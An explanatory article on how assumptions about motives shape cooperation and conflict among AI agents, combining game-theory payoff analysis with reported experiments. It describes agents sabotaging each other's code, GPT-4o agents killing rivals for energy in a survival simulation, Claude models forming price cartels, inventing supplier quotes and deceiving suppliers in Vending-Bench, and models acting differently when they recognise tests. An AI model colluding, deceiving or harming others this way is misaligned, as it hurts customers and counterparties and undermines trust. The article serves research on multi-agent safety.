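# Cooperation and conflict among AI agents: how assumptions about their motives change the outcome

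## Agents, motives and the games used to model them

When several AI agents act in the same environment, what each achieves depends on what the others do. They may work together, get in each other's way, fight, or combine against people outside the group. Researchers study these outcomes with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and with experiments on the agents that companies now deploy.

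Most of those agents are LLM agents, which are large language models that act repeatedly, through tools or moves in a game, guided by a prompt and a record of their own past steps. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines them more briefly as LLMs "autonomously using tools in a loop". *AECP* (2026) describes a coding agent in which the model picks an action, such as editing a file or running a test. A surrounding layer of software, the harness, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then picks its next action.

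Sometimes all the agents in a system serve one user, as in the research tool Anthropic describes, where a lead agent splits a question into parts and starts subagents that search at the same time. But agents serving different users can also work in the same codebase. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with 155 pairs of coding tasks. In the "contradictory" pairs, two developers request clashing changes to the same code, although a solution that satisfies both exists. When one agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received both requests, it satisfied both in 62% of cases. When two such agents each received one request and did not know about each other, they satisfied both in 16%, even though neither had a hostile motive.

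Agents may clash far less often in ordinary work than in tasks built for an experiment. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, found interference in 97% of runs on tasks they had constructed, but in only one of 834 runs on pairs of real changes to Django, a web framework. However, developers had already reviewed and merged the real changes, so most conflicts may have been removed before the test.

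Agents also meet in markets. NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling* reports on a December 2025 trial in which agents for 69 Anthropic employees wrote listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in a week. The employees only handed over the goods. Researchers also observe groups of agents in test environments. In one study, by the research group Bau Lab (2026), two agents began to coordinate against a recurring attempt to manipulate them, though nobody had told them to.

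### Whose assumption, and about whom

A motive here is what an agent's choices aim at, whether or not the agent has an inner life. "Assumptions about motives" can refer to what a modeller supposes the agents want, what an agent in fact pursues, or what each agent believes about the others, and these can easily differ.

The modeller, whoever predicts or designs the interaction, usually starts by assuming that agents are self-interested, meaning that each counts only its own payoff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an online course, acknowledges that AI agents need not behave this way and that developers could build them to be altruistic. But it argues that developers also have financial reasons to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit.

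The assumption of self-interest can predict people's behavior poorly. In experiments on social dilemmas, games in which individual and group interests diverge, people cooperate more than rational egoists would, and their cooperation declines over anonymous repetitions, as *The stability of conditional cooperation* notes. Some researchers attribute the decline to selfish players slowly learning the game, while others attribute it to people who cooperate only as long as other players do, and the same moves are consistent with both motives.

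An agent's goals depend on its prompt and its training, and the prompt alone can be a poor guide to results. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* describes a trial in which Anthropic's agents swapped books on behalf of 201 employees. Half the agents were told to be ruthless; the rest also had to make sure everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Yet ruthless instructions improved employees' results by only 0.02 points on the trial's score, while using the larger Opus model instead of the smaller Haiku improved them by 0.12 points.

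The attributed motive, the one an agent believes another to have, may be wrong. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of one model to translate the same Python program, each into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon treated each other's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. None had been told to obstruct the others, and the conflict arose because the three tasks could not all succeed.

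The same sabotage could have had other causes. Agents that really wanted each other to fail would have acted in much the same way, and they would have been right about everyone's motives. A designer who assumed that other agents would be hostile could also have caused it by telling each agent to guard its work against intruders. Someone who sees only the damage cannot tell which of these happened, but the remedy depends on it. A message explaining the clashing tasks might end a fight that began with a false belief, but it would not stop agents that wanted to fight.

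### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

Game theorists represent motives as payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is by the agent's own measure. Suppose two agents send jobs to one server. An agent cooperates by sending jobs at a modest rate and defects by flooding the server to get ahead of the other.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R, R = 3, 3 | S, T = 0, 5 |
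| **Agent defects** | T, S = 5, 0 | P, P = 1, 1 |

The first payoff in each cell goes to the agent that chooses the row. T, the "temptation", is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. R, the "reward", is what each agent gets when both cooperate, and P, the "punishment", is what each gets when both defect. S, the "sucker's payoff", goes to a cooperator whose partner defects.

If the other agent cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other agent defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is therefore dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Two self-interested agents both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

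Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If one agent switched to cooperation, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to defection would raise its payoff from 3 to 5. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it can be bad for every player.

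This game is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the researchers Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists at Stanford. The analysis above covers a single round and changes when the game is repeated, because an agent can then respond to a defection by defecting in a later round.

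The payoff table has to include everything the agent takes into account. If an agent's choices give some weight to the other agent's payoff, then 5 overstates how much it values exploiting the other, and a modeller who keeps the 5 will predict a defection that may not happen.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

The same four numbers in a different order make a different game.

| Game | Order | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without randomising |
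|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | One defects and the other cooperates |

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each agent does best by making the same choice as its partner, so its decision depends on what it expects the partner to do. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperation yields 5p on average and defection yields 3p + (1 − p), so cooperation is the better choice when p is above one third. Two agents that would both prefer to cooperate will both defect if each puts the other's chance of cooperating below one third.

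In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves, or cooperates, loses face. If both defect, they crash, which is the worst result for both. The expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) for cooperating and 5p for defecting, where p is the probability that the other agent cooperates. Cooperation is therefore better when p is below one third. Expecting the other agent to defect leads an agent to cooperate in chicken and to defect in the stag hunt, but makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

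*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) names the two reasons for defecting. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of also defecting. The prisoner's dilemma has both, the stag hunt has only fear, and chicken has only greed. Both terms can safely be applied to software because, as Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) stress in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, they refer to differences between payoffs, not to emotions or thought processes.

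Lowering a single payoff can remove greed but leave fear in place. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) holds R at 3, P at 1 and S at 0, and varies T, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, between 1 and 5. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T is above 3 and a stag hunt when T is between 1 and 3. Lowering T below 3 therefore makes mutual cooperation stable, but agents that distrust each other can still fail to cooperate. The security dilemma, in which one side's precautions alarm the other, starts from that kind of distrust.

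Agents' behaviour alone often does not reveal which game they are in. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. In the runs where they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests at 30 per second. In one run, there were 2.4 million job requests and 117 accepted jobs. This looks like mutual defection, which could come from agents trying to exploit the others or from agents that only wanted to avoid falling behind. Anthropic explains it without either motive. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so when one chooses badly, the others usually do too.

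### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed, and by whether cooperation among them is desirable.

Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" to mean a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a case in which several sub-agents were rebuilding one software library. One wrote code that returned file permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". This and other mismatches led to nine failures in the first joint test run. Hammond and colleagues produced miscoordination deliberately by training one GPT-3.5 model to yield to the right for emergency vehicles, as in their US protocol, and another to yield to the left,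 as in their Indian one. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but a stronger model would face the same difficulty if it had no time to learn the other driver's convention.

Conflict requires mixed motives, meaning that the agents' goals differ but overlap enough that all could gain from some arrangement. In such a setting, Hammond and colleagues count an outcome as conflict if some other outcome would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off. This includes war, but also mutual defection with a payoff of 1 each, even though neither agent has attacked the other. If the agents' goals are completely opposed, one can gain only if another loses, so they have no joint gain to miss.

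Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group have reason not to want. The standard example is firms that together hold prices above the competitive level. Colluding agents also typically have mixed motives, and the same payoff table can describe them if the two agents are sellers and "cooperate" means keeping the price high. The payoff of 3 each, which was a success on the shared server, is now a failure because customers pay for it. Hammond and colleagues add that agents with fully shared interests can also collude, if those interests conflict with what people want.

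Real cases do not always fit one class. Mediratta and colleagues paired requests from separate developers, but one program could satisfy both, so the drop to 16% is closer to miscoordination than to conflict. Anthropic's migration test involved conflict because the goals were incompatible as written, even though the agents were copies of the same model.

*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, uses the same classes but separates miscoordination more sharply from conflict and collusion. It treats miscoordination as a true failure, in which agents miss their own objectives, and holds that common standards and error handling can reduce it. It regards conflict and collusion as the direct result of agents maximising their utility, and holds that safety training will not prevent them where the harmful act yields the most utility. Hammond and colleagues make the milder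 claim that miscoordination should become rarer as agents grow more capable, while conflict and collusion may get worse.

The harder claim assumes that training leaves the agent's utility unchanged. If training changes the agent's aims, it also changes the payoffs in the table, and once T is below R, the agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator than by exploiting it. But Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. For example, three agents working on the same program can still conflict if each faithfully serves a user who wants a different programming language.

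## What the agent itself wants: self-interest, concern for others and survival

Two agents can face the same payoff table and choose differently because one of them cares what happens to the other. Adding that concern to the payoffs shows how much concern an agent needs before it will cooperate. The amount varies widely between tables, and a moderate amount can turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken or a stag hunt.

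### Adding concern for others to the payoffs

Suppose an agent values each outcome at

u = own payoff + α × other's payoff

where α is the weight it gives to one unit of the other agent's payoff. An agent with α = 0 is purely self-interested. With α = 1 it counts both payoffs equally, so it prefers whichever outcome has the larger total. A negative α means that the agent would rather see the other do badly, and two agents with α = −1 have exactly opposed interests.

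The agent that chooses the row then values the four outcomes as follows.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R + αR | S + αT |
| **Agent defects** | T + αS | P + αP |

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when R + αR ≥ T + αS. Collecting the terms in α gives α(R − S) ≥ T − R, so the condition is

α ≥ (T − R) / (R − S)

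If the other agent defects, cooperating is at least as good when S + αT ≥ P + αP, which gives

α ≥ (P − S) / (T − P)

Each threshold is the agent's loss from cooperating divided by the other agent's gain. Against a cooperator, the agent gives up T − R (greed) and raises the other's payoff from S to R. Against a defector, it gives up P − S (fear) and raises the other's payoff from P to T.

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Threshold against a cooperator | Threshold against a defector | T, R, P, S as valued at α = 0.5 | Resulting game |
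|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 5, 4.5, 1.5, 2.5 | Chicken |
| 4, 3, 1, −2 | 1/5 | 1 | 3, 4.5, 1.5, 0 | Stag hunt |

The two agents that share a server have payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They still face a prisoner's dilemma if α is below 1/4, play chicken if it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and each cooperate whatever the other does if it is above 2/3. At α = 0.5, an agent's concern for the other removes its fear but leaves some greed. If the other floods the server, the agent loses one unit by holding back but the other gains four, which the agent counts as two, so it holds back. If the other holds back, the agent gains two units by flooding and the other loses three, which the agent counts as 1.5, so it floods.

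A self-interested agent can exploit a concerned one. If one agent has α = 0.5 and the other has α = 0, the self-interested agent floods the server whatever the other does and gets a payoff of 5, while the concerned agent gives way and gets 0. The concerned agent has chosen well by its own measure, since it values this outcome at 2.5 and mutual flooding at only 1.5. But its choice may not serve the customer whose jobs it was supposed to run.

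Suppose the payoffs are 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and −2 for being exploited. The agent that cooperates alone now suffers more. It may, for example, have already paid for server time that the other agent then uses up. A weight α of only 1/5 on the other's payoff is enough to stop an agent exploiting a cooperator. But cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own payoff by three and raises the defector's by three, so an agent will do it only if α is at least 1. At α = 0.5 the game is a stag hunt in which mutual cooperation is worth 4.5, exploiting a cooperator 3, mutual defection 1.5 and being exploited 0. Neither agent wants to exploit a cooperator, but each still prefers to defect if the other does. Two agents that care about each other will therefore both defect if each thinks the other's chance of cooperating is below one half.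 Where defecting means attacking, that distrust is a reason to strike first.

In this second game, agents that care more about each other need less trust to cooperate. An agent needs to expect the other to cooperate with a probability of at least (3 − 3α)/(2 + 2α), which is one half at α = 0.5 and one sixth at α = 0.8. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium for any α below 1.

### Agents that care about the world and disagree about it

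An agent can be entirely unselfish and still have α = 0, because α measures concern for what the *other agent* wants. For example, two agents might advise the manager of a reservoir, one aiming to protect the fish in the river below and the other to irrigate farms. Each can report its water needs honestly or exaggerate them. If only one exaggerates, it gets most of the water. If both do, the manager stops trusting either and releases the water in a way that serves both purposes badly. Neither agent wants anything for itself, but if each cares only about its own cause, their payoffs can be those of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

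Making both agents care more about their causes would not help, because it would multiply all four payoffs by the same number and leave the thresholds, which are ratios, unchanged. If each agent regards the other's cause as harmful, it gives the other's payoff a negative weight α, and the joint gain from cooperation shrinks. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is worth 2 more than mutual defection to a self-interested agent, but only 1 more to an agent with α = −0.5.

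The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists alignment and altruism as separate properties for this reason among others. Alignment concerns whose interests or which values an agent serves, while altruism is its willingness to accept a material loss to benefit others. The Foundation warns that failures to cooperate could be catastrophic even among aligned agents. The severity of the problem would depend on what the agents disagree about. If the two reservoir agents both wanted the region to prosper and differed only over how much water the fish need, better data could settle the matter, but it would help much less if they put different values on fish and farms.

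### Reasoning models in public-goods games

Researchers cannot read α off a language model, but they can put the model in a game with known payoffs and see what it does. Many use the public-goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for several players. Each of N players receives some tokens and contributes any number of them to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor m, greater than 1 but smaller than N, and divides it equally:

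payoff = tokens kept + m × (total contributions) / N

A contributed token returns only m/N to the player who gave it, so a self-interested player in a single round gives nothing. The token also brings m/N to each of the other N − 1 players. If a player values each of their payoffs at α times its own, contributing is worthwhile when α ≥ (N − m) / (m(N − 1)).

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four ordinary models with "reasoning" counterparts, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In one game, each player in a group of four could keep 100 points or contribute them all to a pot that was doubled and shared equally. A player who contributes loses 50 points and the other three gain 150 between them, so the threshold is one third. They also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which the threshold is one half whether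 the partner cooperates or defects, and a dictator game, in which the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has none. Each model played each game 100 times.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Contributed in the public-goods game (of 100) | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma (of 100) | Average points given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 50 → 42 |
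| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 41 → 32 |

A fixed weight on others' points does not fit the dictator game results, which counts against the obvious reading that reasoning lowers the weight a model gives to others. In that game, the giver loses exactly one point for each point given, so an agent with α below 1 should keep everything and one with α above 1 should give everything away. GPT-4o split the points equally in 99% of trials, which looks more like a rule of equal division. DeepSeek-V3 also gave away about half, yet it cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. A dislike of unequal outcomes could explain both of DeepSeek-V3's results if it expected its partner to defect, because cooperating would then have left it with nothing and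 the partner with 300 points.

Reasoning may also lead a model to adopt a motive that the prompt didn't specify. When Li and Shirado told GPT-4o to work through the public-goods game in steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% with fifteen steps, and most of the fall came within the first five or six. In one five-step run, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt had only described the rules and left everything else, including "preferable strategies", uncertain. A model that breaks such a problem into steps has to decide what to optimise, and the standard textbook answer is its own payoff. Reasoning does not always lead to self-interest, however, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed when it reasoned.

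Li and Shirado then had mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds. Within a group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. Everyone earned less in groups with more copies of o1, and average earnings fell from 3,932 points in groups of GPT-4o alone to 740 in groups of o1 alone. But o1's defection depended on its partners. It cooperated more when it played with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o cooperated less when it played with o1.

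Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar divide in a more elaborate game. Seven copies of one model played fifteen rounds. Each copy had 20 tokens per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Before contributing, each chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. The prompt gave the rules and the history but no goal. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 of human players in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and in 69% of its decisions it gave 5 tokens or fewer.

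The contrast is less clear than the title suggests. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, has three settings for how long it reasons, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting to 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. The highest setting had only one run, as did o1-preview, so this may be noise, but it does not support a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation.

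High contributions need not come from concern for others either. Llama explained one contribution of 20 tokens as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". If all seven agents are in one group, however, contributing lowers Llama's own payoff, because it gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Llama also mentioned that a large contribution might influence how others used rewards and punishments, which is a sound self-interested reason if the rewards are large enough. In a group of that size, contributing all 20 tokens costs an agent about 15, so it would need more than 15 tokens in extra rewards to come out ahead. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas the human players did the opposite.

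Models that cooperated explained their choices very differently from those that defected. Agents in the increasingly cooperative groups were 63 percentage points more likely to give cooperative arguments than agents in the increasingly defecting ones, who more often cited the Nash equilibrium or the advantages of free-riding. These results depend on how GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories and on the assumption that the stated reasons produced the choices.

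An earlier simulation suggests that what an agent reasons about matters, as well as how much it reasons. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, LLM agents shared a resource that they could exhaust. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that smaller models consistently depleted it despite good intentions. But agents did better when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites this improvement as a good example of how to study a single property of an agent. Agents who consider what would happen if everyone did the same are reasoning about the effect of a shared policy, whereas o1-mini's explanations were about the effect of one agent's contribution if the others' stayed the same.

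All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since trained several newer generations. The results show that two versions of a model from one company can behave very differently in a social dilemma. The results are poor evidence of how any current reasoning model would play.

### Contributions that help nobody

A model that always contributes may do so only out of habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. Six copies of a model start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p, which the experimenters varied from 0 to 1.

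An equal share of the target is 20 units. If everyone contributes that share, each player ends with 20. If nobody contributes, each ends with 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half. At p = 0.1, a group that contributes nothing keeps an average of 36 units per player, so even agents that valued one another's payoffs as much as their own would have no reason to contribute unless they were strongly averse to risk. At p = 0, even strongly risk-averse agents would have no reason to contribute, because there is no catastrophe to prevent.

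Four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero. The table gives the average contribution per player at zero risk under three prompts. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and stated that the group "must" reach the target. The neutral prompt removed such language. The last prompt added to the neutral version that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

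| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, own payoff as goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The contributions under the first two prompts benefited no one, so concern for others' payoffs cannot explain them, however strong it is. A default of paying an equal share explains most of them, but Grok 4.20 paid nearly everything it had. When the prompt named the model's own payoff as the goal, three of these four models changed what they did at zero risk, so they could act on that goal once it was stated. At positive risk, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, given the same instruction, paid about 20 units whether the risk p was 0.1 or 0.9. Only GPT-5.6 Luna responded strongly to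 the size of the risk, paying 7.7 units at 0.1 and 20.1 at 0.9.

The defaults persisted even when models could identify the right answer. In separate calls under the original prompt, Huynh and colleagues asked which plan had the higher average payoff, contributing 2 units every round or contributing nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed. In the original experiment, people did respond to the risk. Half of the groups met the target when p was 0.9, and none did when p was 0.1.

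Behaviour that looks like greed can be a habit. Groups of Qwen3-235B nearly always missed the target because most players contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. At p = 0.9, a self-interested player with 22 units left would contribute its final 2 units if they would complete the pool, because it would then keep 20 units for certain instead of 2.2 on average. Qwen3-235B skipped the last contribution as often when the group needed it as when it did not, so it appears to have followed the round number. This harmed the other players just as greed would have. With one Qwen3-235B among five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, although groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed it.

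Huynh and colleagues ran only ten games per condition and tried only one wording of the selfish goal. They did not tell any model to maximise the *group's* payoff, so contributions could have fallen because the models had an explicit goal, not because the goal was selfish. The models also had to add up the pool themselves, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the payments they made after reaching the target, but cannot explain the payments they made when the risk was zero.

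The result makes GPT-4o's 96% in the public-goods game harder to interpret. GPT-4o may have contributed out of concern for the other players, since contributions did help them, or it may contribute by default whenever a prompt describes a group project. Li and Shirado did not include a version in which the contribution was useless, which is the only way to distinguish these explanations.

### Survival as a motive

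Survival can matter even to an agent with no attachment to its own existence, because an agent that has stopped running cannot finish its task. Trying to survive can also put agents in direct conflict when they all need a scarce resource. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested this in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model of creatures that compete for food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays still, and it dies when its energy runs out. Agents can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take what it has. The researchers explained these rules in the prompt but did not tell the agents to survive.

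When energy was plentiful, GPT-4o agents shared it often and attacked only occasionally. In the scarcity trials, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and one GPT-4o agent sent the other agent the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash each attacked in 50% of trials. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

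Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but all their percentages are multiples of one sixth, and their standard deviations also fit six trials per condition. The drop would then be from five attacks in six trials to one in six. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and comparing eight models makes it more likely that at least one would show such a difference. Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked in half of its trials with or without the sentence. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, their table shows attacks only without the sentence, while their text describes the reverse.

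Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct because it faded when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Another explanation fits at least as well. Fiction about two starving strangers often ends in violence, and a language model trained on human writing may continue the kind of story its prompt begins, which changes when the prompt calls the situation a game. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to survival-oriented reasoning in human text and leave open whether it amounts to real goals or sophisticated pattern matching.

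GPT-4o's choices in other games make a stable motive even less likely. A killing transfers 20 units of energy from one agent to another, so in that respect it resembles a dictator game in which the model can also take from the other player. In Li and Shirado's dictator game, GPT-4o almost always chose an equal division. But in the scarcity trials, where the energy was already divided equally, GPT-4o usually killed the other agent to get its share.

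A second experiment tested whether agents would follow an instruction that endangered them. They had to fetch treasure from the north, and in one condition the only route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o followed the instruction in every trial with a safe route, but in only a third of trials with the poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro crossed the poison every time. In the earlier scarcity trials, Gemini-2.5-Pro had killed for energy half of the time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which usually refused to cross the poison, had usually given its energy away. If a single survival drive explained both experiments, the models that killed for energy should also have avoided the poison.

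The remedy depends on whether GPT-4o killed the other agent out of a survival instinct or because it was continuing a story, though the harm is the same either way. If the wording of the prompt caused the violence, a change of wording could prevent it. But that would be a weak safeguard against an agent that pursued its survival across many settings.

### Vending-Bench Arena: the same goal with different training

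Agents in commercial simulations have an explicit goal, usually profit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with disruptions. In the multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, all the agents run machines at the same location, and Futurism reports that this leads to price wars. Claude Opus 4.6 responded by forming a cartel to fix prices.

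Agents can form a cartel of this kind without caring about each other. An agent with α = 0 will keep its price high if it expects its rivals to do the same and expects a price war if it undercuts them. The Arena can show how far an agent will go for money, and this has changed from one Claude model to the next although the goal has stayed the same. Andon Labs had observed deception and power-seeking in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found neither in Opus 4.8, which still joined price cartels, but less often.

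Anthropic trained the later version without a component on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents that it had used for Opus 4.7, after finding that the component had contributed to misbehaviour. If this change explains the difference in behaviour, the agent's conduct depended on how it had learned to pursue profit as well as on the instruction to pursue it. However, successive models differ in many ways, so isolating the component's effect would require comparing two models that differ only in that component.

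Opus 4.8 also did much worse as a business. It lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, and Andon Labs notes that it fell for scam suppliers. These results may owe more to its lack of practice against adversarial agents than to its more honest behavior. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer with a faulty item, and it still made more money than Opus 4.7, which invented quotes and paid no refunds.

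The improvement did not last. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model was the only agent to propose price collusion in an Arena match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

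TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* blames such conduct on "a narrow target and too much room to maneuver", and recommends human review of supplier negotiations and refund refusals. Those limits are sensible for a company that deploys an agent. But the narrow target doesn't fully explain the conduct, because GPT-5.5 also pursued profit and treated its customers and suppliers honestly. It did join price cartels, however, so an agent's honesty towards the people it deals with directly may not extend to the customers who pay the cartel's prices.

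### What simple games can still test

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that further rounds of the prisoner's dilemma are unlikely to reveal much about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Simple games leave out much of what matters in real interactions, while complicated ones make it hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Models also respond to framing that should be irrelevant, and their training data probably includes the classic games. The Foundation adds that current agents are not very strategic, so their cooperation may come from incompetence and disappear as they improve. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

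Much of this fits the experiments. One sentence about a game appears to have changed GPT-4o's behaviour in the survival simulation, and four of Huynh and colleagues' five models paid for protection against a catastrophe that could not happen. The prompts also do little to hide the test. Li and Shirado's prompt begins by telling the model that it is in a study, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompt names the public-goods game. If GPT-4o is really less violent when it believes it is playing a game, tests that are easy to recognise as tests could understate the danger.

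The objection that agents are not strategic has held up less well. It relies partly on research from 2024, and Fable 5's plan to make a competitor dependent on it was strategic by any ordinary standard. Huynh and colleagues' results show that the weakness persists in some models now on sale, but all five were models a company might choose to run in large numbers, and Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 ran without a reasoning mode. The habits of these models, and the cooperation those habits produce, are therefore not a reliable basis for predicting how the most capable agents will behave.

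The Foundation proposes instead to study properties of agents one at a time, such as altruism, spite, trustworthiness and the ability to predict others. Researchers would measure each property across many different tasks and separately establish how it affects interactions. The Foundation concedes that this could fail if researchers define the properties badly or overlook an important one. It also accepts that researchers can use simulations to check whether agents with known properties produce the predicted outcome.

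Stylised games suit that kind of check because researchers can choose payoffs for which competing explanations predict different choices. Huynh and colleagues did this for concern and habit with their zero-risk condition. The thresholds for α allow a similar test. Suppose an agent knows its partner's move and gives the partner's payoff a stable weight of 0.5. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it should do the opposite of its partner, and with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −2, it should do the same as its partner. Whichever move the partner made, an agent that cooperates out of habit would cooperate in both games, and a self-interested agent would defect in both. If an agent made the choices that concern for others predicts, and still made them when the researchers described the same payoffs as a dispute over server time or a delivery contract, that would be much better evidence of concern than a high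 rate of cooperation in one game.

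## Fear of being attacked: the security dilemma and pre-emption

An agent that wants nothing from its neighbour may still attack if it expects the neighbour to attack first. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) quotes Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that people attack for gain, safety and reputation. He thought a few people who enjoy conquest could make everyone else aggressive, because those who only defended themselves would not survive long.

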